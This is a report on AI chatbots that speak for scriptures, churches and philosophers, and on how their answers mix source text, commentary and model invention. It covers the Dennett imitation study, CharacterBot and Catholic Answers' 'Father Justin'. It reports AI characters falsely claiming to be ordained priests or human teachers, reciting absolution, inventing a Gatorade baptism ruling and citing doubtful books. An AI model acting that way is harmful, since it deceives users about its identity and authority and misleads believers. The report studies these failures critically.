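# Separating source text, commentary and model invention in AI assistants that speak for an authority

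## What comes from the text, the commentator and the model

Some AI assistants answer questions in the name of an authority, such as a scripture, a church, a school of religious law or a philosopher. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue a text word by word. If a user asks what the Qur'an requires of someone in debt, or how Confucius would have regarded a change of career, part of the answer may come from the authority's own text, part from people who have interpreted that text, and part from the model alone. All of it appears in the same typeface and tone, so a reader who doesn't already know the text can't easily tell which part is which.

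Most such assistants are religious. In a June 2026 Asia Times article, Coventry University researchers Adam James Fenton and Chris Shannahan reported finding chatbots for every major religion, most of them without official approval. Some work as helpers on a faith group's own website. "Apostle Stephen", the chatbot of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, led Fenton through a prayer for salvation and kept asking for his phone number. Others offer spiritual guidance unofficially, and Fenton and Shannahan see most of the danger in these. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* lists bots built around individual figures, including the Apostle Paul, Martin Luther, Confucius and the Delphic oracle.

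Many people ask a general assistant about religion. ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests on religion each week, according to an OpenAI analysis of the year to September 2026, summarised in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% concern Islam and 34% Christianity, and 22 million a week are about studying religious texts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that people ask for help with difficult passages and also for relevant commentaries. Presumably few of these users ask ChatGPT to speak as a prophet. Usage data for specialised bots are less complete, but Scientific American reports that QuranGPT, which a student in Kolkata launched in 2023, has had hundreds of thousands of users in all.

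The content of an answer can have three origins, which this report calls *layers*. The *primary text* is the work whose authority the assistant invokes, such as the Qur'an, a council document or a philosopher's own book. *Commentary* is what an identifiable human interpreter or school says the primary text means or requires. *Extrapolation* is a claim that the model produced and that appears in neither the primary text nor the commentary. The interpreter or school must be identifiable because a phrase like "scholars agree that" gives the reader nobody to look up, and the claim behind it may well be the model's own.

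### A worked example

Suppose that someone asks an assistant for Jewish texts how to behave in arguments online. Here is an invented answer that keeps the layers apart:

> Leviticus 19:18 reads, "Love your fellow as yourself." Rashi's commentary on the verse quotes Rabbi Akiva, "This is a fundamental principle of the Torah." One way to apply the verse is to wait an hour before answering a stranger who has insulted you online, though neither source deals with the internet.

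The words from Leviticus are primary text, but they are in English, and a translation contains a little interpretation. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, prints the verse with "Israelite" in square brackets after "fellow", while a study sheet on Sefaria omits the word. The bracketed word specifies who counts as a fellow, and the Hebrew has no equivalent for it. A careful assistant would name the translation and keep the brackets.

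The sentence about Rashi contains two layers of commentary. Rashi, who lived in northern France from 1040 to 1105, is the best-known Jewish commentator on the Bible, but here he is repeating a remark Akiva made about nine centuries earlier. The Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary on Leviticus, preserves the remark. A complete label therefore needs both names. *Put a Little Love in Your Heart* (Kahn, 2016) points out that Rashi usually draws on rabbinic tradition without naming the author of a teaching, and that this comment is an exception. Rashi also leaves out Ben Azzai's reply to Akiva in the Sifra, that a different verse, Genesis 5:1 on the descendants of Adam, is a greater principle. An assistant that had only Rashi's comment would therefore report a single view and miss the disagreement in the older source.

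The advice to wait an hour is extrapolation. Neither Leviticus, Akiva nor Rashi gives it, and the phrase "one way to apply the verse" makes this plain enough. Now the same answer in one voice:

> The Torah commands you to love your fellow as yourself. This is its fundamental principle, and it requires you to wait an hour before you answer a stranger who has insulted you online.

Very little of the content has changed, but the sources are no longer named. Akiva's judgement is now presented as the Torah's own teaching about itself, and a rule the model invented is presented as a commandment. Someone who finds the hour's wait silly now appears to be disagreeing with scripture.

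An assistant that gives a single reading as what "the verse means" takes a side in an old argument without telling the reader that there is one. Among the commentaries that Sefaria collects on this verse, the thirteenth-century scholar Ramban calls the command an overstatement, since no one can love another person as they love themselves, and takes it as a demand to wish one's neighbour every good without jealousy. Sforno, in Renaissance Italy, reads it as a rule to want for others what one would want in their place. Moses Mendelssohn thought the love should be equal in quality but not in quantity, and a later commentator objects that this comes close to "what's mine is mine".

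### Four errors

Answers of this kind go wrong in four ways, which the Leviticus example can illustrate.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | Words presented as verbatim differ from the stored text | "Leviticus 19:18 reads, 'Love your fellow more than yourself.'" |
| Misattribution | The answer credits a claim to a text or person that does not make it | "Rashi calls the command an overstatement." (Ramban does.) |
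| Commentary presented as the primary text | An interpreter's claim appears as the content of the text itself | "Leviticus calls this verse the fundamental principle of the Torah." |
| Unmarked extrapolation | The model's own claim appears with no sign that it is the model's | "Judaism requires you to wait an hour before answering an insult." |

The definition of misquotation mentions a stored text because honest translations differ. One Sefaria page has "fellow", "fellow man" and "neighbor" for the same Hebrew word, so a checker needs a particular edition to compare against.

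Presenting commentary as the primary text is strictly speaking a kind of misattribution, but it deserves its own name because it is harder to catch. A checker who searches a library of Jewish texts for the "fundamental principle" remark will find that it is genuine, and perhaps pass an answer that credits it to Leviticus. An invented verse also falls under two headings, extrapolation and misattribution.

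People also make these mistakes without AI. The Sefaria study sheet *Love Your Neighbor As Thyself* attributes an extra sentence to Rashi, against doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Rashi's Hebrew comment in Sefaria's main text contains only Akiva's saying.

Unmarked extrapolation is an error of labelling, and the claim itself may be good. Waiting before answering an insult is sensible advice, and Sforno's reading of the verse lends it some support. Religious and legal traditions could hardly function without people who apply old texts to new situations. Ramban's remarks on jealousy also went beyond the words of Leviticus, but readers know the remarks are his and have been able to weigh his reasons and argue with him for over seven centuries. Mark Graves, a computer scientist who directs the nonprofit AI and Faith, suggested to Scientific American that novelty could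 even be the purpose, and that theologians might have a chatbot trained on Augustine talk with one trained on Aquinas to see what questions came out. In the same article Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science, warned that models invent things, and that people who took the inventions for actual passages of the Qur'an or the New Testament could be badly misled. The two positions are compatible, because Graves's imagined dialogue is harmless as long as everyone knows that neither Augustine nor Aquinas wrote it.

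Advice can be unsound even when it quotes a text correctly. A Methodist leader whom Fenton and Shannahan interviewed distinguished between an AI hallucinating a religious text and misapplying a real one. Scientific American reports that GitaGPT, a chatbot for the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita, has condoned killing in defence of one's *dharma*, or duty, while citing passages from the Gita. If those citations were genuine, checking them would not have exposed the problem. Readers still have to judge a claim for themselves, even when a label shows whose it is.

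### How books keep the layers apart

Scribes and printers handled a version of this problem by giving each layer its own place on the page. In the standard printed Talmud, the central work of rabbinic law, the main text is in the middle in large square letters. Rashi's commentary is in the inner margin, next to the binding, and the Tosafot, notes by French and German scholars of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, are in the outer margin. Hadran's *the layout of a talmud page* adds that in the main text, one abbreviation marks the start of the Mishnah and another the start of the Gemara, the later discussion of it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Talmud and its Shape* dates the Mishnah to about 220 CE and the Gemara to about 500.

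Posen Library's *Bomberg Jerusalem Talmud* credits this design to Daniel Bomberg, a Christian printer from Antwerp who published the complete Talmud in Venice in the early 1520s. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Talmud* traces it back to the Soncino family of printers, whose pages placed the text between the two commentaries by 1508. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Christian Who Set the Talmud’s Layout*, Bomberg's own contribution included fixed page numbers, which let readers anywhere find the same passage. He also printed the Hebrew Bible with its main commentators. Medieval scribes had similarly written the standard gloss on the Latin Bible in the margins and between the lines.

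The layout separates Rashi's commentary from the Talmud, but it doesn't separate his own views from those he repeats. For that, the reader depends on his wording. A chat answer is usually a single column, so the reader has only wording, quotation marks and links to tell the text, the commentator and the model apart.

### How a model acquires an authority's voice

*Persona conditioning* means making a model answer as, or on behalf of, a character or authority. Developers do it with a prompt, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or a combination of these. People often describe a bot as "trained on" a scripture, which could mean any of these methods.

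The easiest method is a prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally doesn't see, which tells the model to answer as, for example, a medieval commentator or a representative of a certain church. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a paper on keeping models responsive to personas, gives the intuition that a role supplies context and so brings out the relevant part of what the model already has. An instruction to write as Rashi can therefore change tone and emphasis, but it doesn't give the model any line of Rashi that it lacked. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins of users, notes that models often drift from an assigned persona in long conversations and contradict their earlier statements. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into testing whether models stay in character. *Deep Persona*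 (2026) finds that these tests often concentrate on consistency of style, so a bot could do well on such a test and still commit all four errors in every answer.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a philosopher's collected works or several thousand questions with answers in an approved style. For each example, the training software compares the model's predicted words with the actual ones and adjusts the weights to make the actual ones more likely. After enough training, the model uses the voice without being instructed to. *AI YOU Town* lists the drawbacks as heavy computation, weak transfer to other personas and a possible loss of general ability. Fine-tuning can also mix the layers, because if the examples include sentences from the authority, its commentators and the developer's staff, they all affect the same weights.

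*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives the model documents without changing its weights. The developer first splits a collection, such as the Hebrew Bible and Rashi's commentary, into passages, and typically stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, software computes a similar list for the question, finds the passages closest to it and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Passages can carry labels for book, author and date, so RAG allows a record of where the supplied material came from. But the model still composes the answer itself, and it may quote a passage, paraphrase it, combine two or add something from its training. *Grounding*, the degree to which the supplied documents support the answer's claims, therefore has to be checked claim by claim. If the developer stored Leviticus and Rashi in one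 file without labels, the source text and commentary were already mixed before the model received them.

Without retrieved documents, the model writes from *memory*, meaning its weights alone, which contain no catalogue of sources. In training, a model may process Leviticus in many translations, Rashi in several, and many sermons, study sheets and web comments that quote both. Each passage slightly adjusts the same weights, and the result is a set of tendencies about which words follow which. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, called a chatbot "just a correlation machine" in Scientific American. The training data also doesn't mark scripture's religious standing. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) found that papers on language technology mostly describe the Bible as large, convenient and available in many languages, and seldom mention that it is religious. It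 also cites an audit of one training collection in 498 languages, which found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them.

A model can still write "Leviticus 19:18" after the verse. It generates the reference the same way it generates the verse, by predicting likely words, and for such a famous line it will nearly always be right because the two appear together so often. For a remark by a minor commentator, the same process can produce a reference that looks just as exact but doesn't lead to the remark. Stronger models get more of these references right, but a reader still has to check the book, or use software that does, to tell which ones are right.

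## The Daniel Dennett model: can readers tell the author from the imitation?

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who died in 2024, wrote for half a century about consciousness, free will and whether machines can think. In 2022 a small team fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on his writings and tested whether people could tell his answers from the model's. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the experiment. The team had already tried the same thing with Immanuel Kant. Dennett appealed to them partly because he was alive and could say what he thought of the imitation, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*.

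*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* lists 15 books and 269 articles as training data, and the training software went through them four times. Strasser (2023) explains in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* that the team asked Dennett's permission first and gave him the final say over who could use the model and which outputs they published.

### One real answer and four imitations

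The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as God, free will and whether dogs feel pain, and he answered each with a written paragraph. They then gave the model the same questions in a prompt formatted as an interview transcript that ended with Dennett's name, so the most likely continuation was an answer in his voice.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, describes how the team chose the model's answers. Once an answer came within five words of the length of Dennett's reply, they cut it at the next full stop. They discarded answers that were too short or contained the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", about a third of the total, and kept the first four that remained for each question rather than picking the best. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three of the 40 answers at the wrong point, but leaving out the affected questions would not have changed the results much.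 The team also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform, which was prudent because one blog reader reported looking for dashes.

Participants saw five answers to each question and guessed which was Dennett's. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

| Group | People | Questions each | Average correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 | 51% |
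| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 5 | 1.2 | 24% |

Dennett or Strasser had recruited the experts personally. Of the blog readers, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The online participants came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for studies. They learned only that one answer was by a well-known philosopher, and they could earn an extra dollar by getting three of the five right.

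The researchers had expected the experts to get 80%, but the experts, who knew Dennett's work well, chose an answer written by the model about half the time. None got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. Someone who recognised Dennett's answer with certainty in about four questions out of ten, and guessed blindly at the rest, would score roughly what the experts did on average. The experts still rated his real answers higher on a five-point scale of how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, giving his an average of 3.5 and the model's 2.3.

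### What the experts mistook for Dennett

The experts identified Dennett's answer 20% of the time on the hardest question and 80% of the time on the easiest. The hardest question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Nineteen chose one of two model answers that, Schwitzgebel notes, conflict with what Dennett had written. Eleven of them chose the answer that some robots already have beliefs and desires, and eight chose the answer that a chess computer's internal representations are a kind of fiction.

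An expert who went by Dennett's older books could reasonably have preferred the imitation, because his early work can be read as readily attributing beliefs to machines. He told Schwitzgebel afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did regard chess computers as agents of a very limited sort. The same difficulty arises with any author who wrote for decades. Fine-tuning on everything at once gives the model no clear way to separate the views of 1978 from those of 2017, and a "Dennett" label without a date would not help much.

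Eleven experts also mistook the model's answer about free will for Dennett's. That answer distinguished several types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Schwitzgebel calls this a standard point among compatibilists, philosophers who think free will can exist even if everything has a prior cause. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer is plausible, but many others have said much the same. The model might have picked it up from Dennett's books or from the vast amount of other text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and readers can't tell which from the answer.

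Another of the model's answers on free will described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, as coming out next year. Elsewhere the model referred to "my new book" *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, published in 2013. Dennett's own text in the training data contains that exact phrase, which was accurate when he wrote it but nine years out of date when the model repeated it. Father Justin, a chatbot presented as a Catholic priest, later went much further with such first-person claims.

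Some people who heard the early results suspected that the model was reciting passages from Dennett, in which case the experts who picked its answers would have been picking Dennett's own words. Two tests reported in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) found little copying. A plagiarism checker found 5% similarity between the answers and its comparison texts, below the 10–15% typical of original work, and flagged no passage as similar to the training data. A search for identical strings found five that were at least seven words long and sixteen that were six words long, all of them book titles or stock phrases.

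The model's answers shown to the experts quoted almost nothing, so a check for misquotation would have found nothing to report. Some sentences restated what Dennett had argued in print. Others, written in the same manner, were extrapolation, including claims he would have rejected.

### Dennett's own verdict

Dennett could sort the machine's answers in a way the experts could not. He told Vice that most were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views entirely wrong, and that he would put his name to a few of the best. Users need this kind of rough sorting, but it took the author himself to do it, so it isn't available for models of Kant or the prophets.

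Dennett called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some uses of such systems. The string search rules out plagiarism in the narrow sense of copying sentences, but Strasser thinks it is at least arguable that a fine-tuned model uses an author's ideas without acknowledgement. In a later talk, available online from the US military media service DVIDS, Dennett argued against making "counterfeit people" and wanted penalties high enough to stop anyone from doing so.

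The team always labelled the model's outputs as machine-generated. The label is honest and prevents the confusion that the experiment measured, but it applies to an answer as a whole. A reader of the labelled answer on robots would still not know whether Dennett believed that Brooks's robots at MIT have beliefs, which is presumably what someone consulting a Dennett model wants to find out. If experts can't tell from the wording which claims are Dennett's, the system has to supply that information, for instance by citing the book and page behind a claim. A system that relies on fine-tuning alone has no record of those sources to cite.

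Style gave readers some clues, but they were unreliable. In his free-will answer, Dennett joked that someone who didn't mind losing the ability to weigh reasons would have to be institutionalised. One commenter on the results post recalled taking this for GPT-3 wandering off the subject, while others thought such abrupt jokes showed that a human had written the answer. Another noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew. According to Strasser, the first version of GPTZero, a program for detecting AI text, did no better than readers and judged all 40 of the model's answers to be human.

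The test was harder than a conversation because participants could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel insisted that it was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and decides whether it is a machine, and he had no doubt that experts who could ask follow-up questions would soon have identified the model. The model also had four chances to produce a tempting answer, since each real answer appeared with four imitations. But the test was easier in that participants knew exactly one answer was real and could compare it with the others. A person using a chatbot sees a single answer and has no genuine one to compare it with.

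An answer can also fool experts without being faithful to Dennett's views. Of the 25 experts, 11 mistook the imitation about robots at MIT for Dennett's answer, even though it contradicted his real one. A clumsy paraphrase of his actual position might well have fooled fewer people but told them more about what he thinks.

### Newer models

GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards, but *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the Dennett experiment when discussing how well experts and general readers can recognise machine-written philosophy. The best recent evidence on imitating single authors comes from fiction and literary nonfiction.

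For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task. Readers then saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written.

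When the models had only instructions and some examples, the trained writers, who also served as expert readers, strongly preferred the human imitations. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports an 82.7% preference for human writing among them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors, and the preference reversed. The statistical model in Chakrabarty and colleagues estimates a 74% chance that expert readers would prefer the AI passage on style, and an 80% chance for college-educated general readers. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written before fine-tuning and 3% of those written after.

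The median cost was $81 per author, and the amount an author had written made little difference. So a model from 2024 could already produce a convincing literary voice cheaply. In interviews, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. The result doesn't replicate the Dennett experiment, though, because the rival passages were by other people imitating the author. A model can sound more like Atwood than a graduate student does and still be easy to tell from Atwood. The passages were also fiction, and an invented scene in Rushdie's style doesn't show what Rushdie believes, which is what matters most for an assistant that speaks for an authority.

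### CharacterBot and the essays of Lu Xun

One project tried to test an imitation's opinions as well as its style. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built CharacterBot to answer as Lu Xun, the Chinese writer who died in 1936 and is famous for his combative essays on society and culture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on 638 essays from 17 of his collections. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small sets of additional weights, which were partly shared across tasks.

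Early on, the model trained on both Lu Xun's original essays and a third-person version written by a language model, with phrases such as "Lu Xun points out" in every paragraph. The third-person version was meant to tie each opinion to its owner and help the model distinguish the views Lu Xun held from those he only described. This distinction matters with a polemical writer, who often repeats an opponent's argument to attack it.

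The team then fine-tuned the model on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about Lu Xun's opinions, answering open questions about them, and rewriting plain sentences in his style. GPT-4o wrote the question sets from the essays, people checked them, and the researchers held back a tenth for testing. CharacterBot's earlier training text named the person who held each opinion, but this stage taught it to speak without naming him. The questions address Lu Xun as "you", and the instructions for writing the model answers forbid the words "Lu Xun", "author" and "article".

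| Test | CharacterBot | Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, share correct | 88.0% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
| Open questions, content (1–5) | 3.214 | 2.828 | 3.214 |
| Open questions, style (1–5) | 2.885 | 2.818 | 2.542 |
| Rewriting, share judged to match his style | 93.7% | 45.6% | 47.1% |

Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, did the scoring for the last three rows. The largest gain by far is in rewriting. On the content of open answers, CharacterBot only matched GPT-4o, which had no special training on the essays. Two human judges with literary expertise did rate CharacterBot higher than GPT-4o on content (3.758 against 3.492), but its lead on style was larger (3.550 against 3.150). When the researchers left out the third-person rewriting, the automatic style score fell to 2.536. They don't report whether the model then confused Lu Xun's views with other people's more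 often, which is what the rewriting was meant to prevent.

Wang and colleagues sort other models' mistakes into five types, including "faulty attribution", in which an answer misstates a cause or the evidence in the text. In their example, models are asked why the most effective critics of the classics are people who have read them. Lu Xun's reason is that such readers know the flaws and can turn the books' own weapons against them. Meta's Llama 3.1 said instead, in Lu Xun's voice, that these readers had once revered the classics and that their passion had faded. This is misattribution in the sense used here, and it is hard to catch because the opinion is Lu Xun's and only the reason is invented. CharacterBot gave the right reason. Wang and colleagues report no count of such errors for any model, so the example can't show how much less often CharacterBot makes them.

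Checking attributions is difficult for people too. In the main text, Wang and colleagues credit Lu Xun's remark about the classics to the wrong essay, though their appendix has the right one. They also fault a commercial model, Tongyi Xingchen, for connecting "Lu Sao" in another essay with Rousseau, but Lu Sao is an older Chinese rendering of Rousseau's name. The model still made a mistake, because it denied ever having mentioned him.

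The scores cover only questions that the essays answer. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep strictly to each text, and CharacterBot had already trained on all 638 essays, so the test mostly measures how well it retained and understood them. That is worth measuring, and 88% is a good result for a small model. But people who consult an imitation of a dead author often want an opinion on something the author never wrote about. If someone asked CharacterBot what Lu Xun thought of social media, it would have to extrapolate, and its training gave it no way to tell the user that it was doing so.

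## Father Justin: a character that claimed a priest's authority

On 23 April 2024, Catholic Answers, a San Diego nonprofit that explains and defends Catholic belief, launched Father Justin, an animated priest with a grey beard who answered spoken questions about the faith. The character was on a public website, whereas Dennett had the final say over who could use the imitation of him. By the end of the next day, Catholic Answers had removed the character's title and clerical collar.

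### Why Catholic Answers chose a priest

Jon Sorensen, the organisation's chief operating officer, told The Pillar, a Catholic news site, that people sent far more questions than the staff could answer, and that many visitors never used the website's search engine. He also wanted his team to learn how AI works. Beyond staff time, the project cost about $10,000. The character drew on Catholic Answers' own library of articles, talks and tracts. Most of that material is commentary, since apologists produced it to explain and defend what the Church teaches. However, in the launch announcement, which Gina Christian (2024) reported for the agency OSV News, IT director Chris Costello said the answers came "from the deep well of Catholic tradition and teaching" and did not mention the apologists.

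The character began as a Franciscan friar, Brother Geppetto, according to Christian (2024), in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*. The team turned him into a parish priest but kept the backdrop, the Basilica of St Francis in Assisi. Sorensen explained that parish priests are more common and that a Franciscan might have seemed to favour one spirituality over others. In a statement the day after the launch, *Just “Justin” for Now*, the organisation's president, Check (2024), wrote that they had also chosen a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and out of respect for the clergy. Costello was confident that nobody would mistake the AI for a human. So the plan was for users to give the answers some of the trust they would give a priest, while knowing that the speaker wasn't one.

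Sorensen said thousands of people had tried the app over six months of testing. The team also fed it questions from real callers to the Catholic Answers radio show, and Costello found the answers different from the hosts' but accurate. The callers' questions were a reasonable test of doctrine, but they could not show how the app would respond to requests that people make only of a priest. Check admitted that nobody had anticipated a request for absolution. Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author who has worked in computer programming, told OSV News that this was a failure of basic testing, and wondered whether the character would try to consecrate bread if a user said they had some.

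### What reporters tested and what users posted

The Pillar's journalist got the most serious results by talking to the character directly. It claimed to have been a priest for 25 years and to belong to the Diocese of Assisi. When asked to hear a confession, it did so, gave a penance and recited the words of absolution. It also told the journalist that baptising a baby with Gatorade, a sports drink, would be all right in an emergency, although the Catholic Church requires water.

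A reporter for the technology site Futurism had a similar conversation, which Al-Sibai describes in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*. The character claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi who had felt called to the priesthood from a young age. When asked about Israel and Palestine, it replied, "I am as real as the faith we share". The app accepted only speech and often recognized it incorrectly.

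The character gave OSV News inconsistent answers. When asked whether it could forgive sins, it replied that as a Catholic priest it had that authority. But when asked to hear a confession and absolve the user, it declined, saying that the sacrament requires a personal encounter, and recommended a local church. *Electric Priest*, an article in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, describes its writer's two hours of trying to provoke errors about papal heresy, the Second Vatican Council, abortion and the Freemasons. The writer found no answer to object to, and in ordinary conversation the character said clearly that it could not give sacraments.

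Other stories come only from users. Katie Conrad, an English professor at the University of Kansas, posted that she got the character to claim it was ordained and could absolve her and marry her. Another user posted screenshots of what looked like a confession. A third claimed that the character had tacitly approved of her marrying her brother, but no reporter seems to have checked this claim. Al-Sibai and The Lamp both present the Gatorade answer as a user's anecdote, but Church Times' *Avatar priest ‘unfrocked’ after online blunders* (2024) attributes it to The Pillar's own test.

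The conflicting results on absolution have at least two possible explanations. An article in the Catholic Review says that Catholic Answers quickly corrected the behaviour after a woman's simulated confession, and that people who tried it later were refused. OSV News may have asked after that correction. The answer may also have depended on the wording, as The Lamp's writer assumed on learning that others had pressed harder. Check told OSV News that some users were deliberately trying to trick the app, and that one who succeeded had a substantial background in AI. However, The Pillar's journalist describes only making a request and doesn't mention any trick.

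### A biography, a ruling and a sacrament

The model may not have invented the false biography. When The Pillar asked whether staff had written the life story or the model had made it up on the spot, Sorensen answered, "Probably a lot of that was written," and explained that a backstory helps keep a character from straying. The Diocese of Assisi fits the backdrop left over from Brother Geppetto. If staff wrote it, the biography is the developer's fiction, which is a separate category from primary text, commentary and extrapolation. Users would have had no way to know this, and the character's claim to a quarter of a century in the priesthood gave them a reason to believe whatever he said next.

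The Gatorade ruling is a harmful extrapolation. It may come from the Church's real rule that anyone, even a layperson, can baptise in an emergency. A model that has learned that emergencies loosen the requirements could easily loosen the wrong one, in this case the requirement to use water. A parent who followed the advice would believe that a dying child had been baptised, but the Church would not recognise the baptism.

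According to The Lamp, users who asked Father Justin for absolution got a standard recitation of the formula. This was a different kind of error, because Catholic teaching reserves absolution to a priest and no priest was present. A program that compared the answer with the official rite would presumably have found the words correct and passed it. Checking quotations can't catch this kind of error, because the words are meant to absolve, and whether they do depends on who says them.

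The character said all of this, including its ruling on Gatorade, in the same voice it used for real doctrine. It told Futurism that the Church teaches that masturbation is "a grave moral disorder", which is a fair account of Catholic teaching. But it cited no document, so a listener couldn't tell whether the phrase came from the Vatican, from one of Catholic Answers' apologists or from the model.

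The character did name its source once, when OSV News asked whether it had received any hateful feedback. It replied that as an AI it didn't get mail, then quoted the Gospel of Matthew, which it identified by name, on the blessedness of those whom people insult and persecute. The verse is primary text, but the model added the suggestion that Jesus's promise to his persecuted followers applies to an unpopular app.

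### What changed with the collar

The character stopped answering at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 24 April. A few hours later it was back in a button-down shirt as "just Justin". Check said in a statement that the priest was distracting people from the app's purpose of giving sound answers, and promised a new lay character within a week or so. Check told OSV News that both the character and some of its answers had drawn criticism, but that some people had "simply reacted to a cartoon priest".

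The change largely dealt with the false claim to holy orders. When Futurism asked the new version about its past, it denied ever having been a priest, a deacon or a bishop. The Lamp's writer asked it for a blessing, and it declined. The writer then argued that Justin should be able to baptise because he is a layperson and laypeople can baptise. The app agreed that a layperson can baptise, but when it came to the baptism it replied that it was "not a real man" and that it only provided information. Even under this pressure, it gave a better answer than the priest version had given The Pillar.

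The lay Justin still claimed a false credential. It told Futurism that it had dedicated its life to studying the faith, and a moment later that it was an AI. A life of study is a smaller claim than ordination, but it lends false authority to the kind of answers the app was there to give.

Presenting the character as a lay theologian could not prevent errors like the Gatorade ruling, because a lay theologian can get baptism wrong as easily as a priest can. Sorensen planned to fix such errors as people found them, much as staff apologists already corrected weak answers on the website. That works for errors that somebody notices and reports. Neither Sorensen in his interview nor Check in his statement mentioned giving users the source of each claim, which would have let them look up the rule on baptism themselves.

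### Jesus AI, which admits that it can be wrong

Just Like Me, a company in California, sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus for $1.99 a minute, or 45 minutes a month for $49.99. Its chief executive, Chris Breed, said the company trained the model on the King James Bible and sermons by preachers it has not identified, according to KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, an Associated Press story from 2026.

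Jesus AI is much more candid about itself than Father Justin was. In a video call described in ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat ‘Jesus AI’ Like the Real Jesus?*, it told the reporter that it was not the living Christ, that talking to it was not prayer and that it could make mistakes. It encouraged her to check its answers against scripture or with people she trusted.

She asked what its answers were based on, and it named three books besides the Bible. One was Richard Trench's *Notes on the Parables of Our Lord*, a real Victorian work. The others were *The World Light* by Walter Walsh and *The Master and His Methods* by "E.M. Bounce", and ChurchLeaders could not verify that either exists. "Bounce" might be a mishearing of E. M. Bounds, an American Methodist who wrote popular books on prayer. But unless software supplies the list, the titles are as unreliable as any other reference a model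 writes from memory.

The company's account is hardly more specific. Co-founder Jeff Tinsley told ChurchLeaders that Jesus AI relies on the King James text, including "the red letters", and on "broadly accepted interpretations", but he did not name the interpreters. Red-letter Bibles print the words of Jesus in red so that readers can tell them from the words of the Gospel writers. Jesus AI removes that distinction by delivering everything in the voice of Jesus.

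A reply to the Associated Press shows how little the disclaimer helps people judge a particular sentence. Asked about AI and religion, the avatar called AI a tool for exploring scripture, "like a lamp that lights a path while we walk with God". The image closely resembles Psalm 119:105, which in the King James Version reads, "Thy word is a lamp unto my feet, and a light unto my path." The avatar's version puts AI in the place of God's word. Someone who knows the psalm will notice the substitution, but someone who doesn't may well think that the Bible supports using chatbots, even if they remember that they were talking to a machine.

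Cameron Pak, a Christian software engineer who reviews apps for believers, has separate criteria requiring that an app clearly identify itself as AI and that it not fabricate or misrepresent scripture. Jesus AI met the first requirement in its conversation with ChurchLeaders. To judge whether it met the second, a user would have to know which sentences it presents as scripture.

### Religious teachers who do not exist

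Some AI characters don't even make the first disclosure. In August 2026 the Jesuit magazine America carried a Religion News Service report on them, *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026). Yang Mun, an AI-generated elderly monk in a saffron robe, has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers and a website that sells books and a healing programme. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through the Instagram page during an interview and could not find a statement that he was AI-generated. However, *AI Spiritual Advisors*, on the blog of the Christian ministry Amazing Facts, mentions an "AI Content" label that a careful viewer may notice. In one video Mun prescribes coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain. "This is not Buddhist at all," said Mirghafori, who also objected to the use of the robe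 to gain the trust people place in monks.

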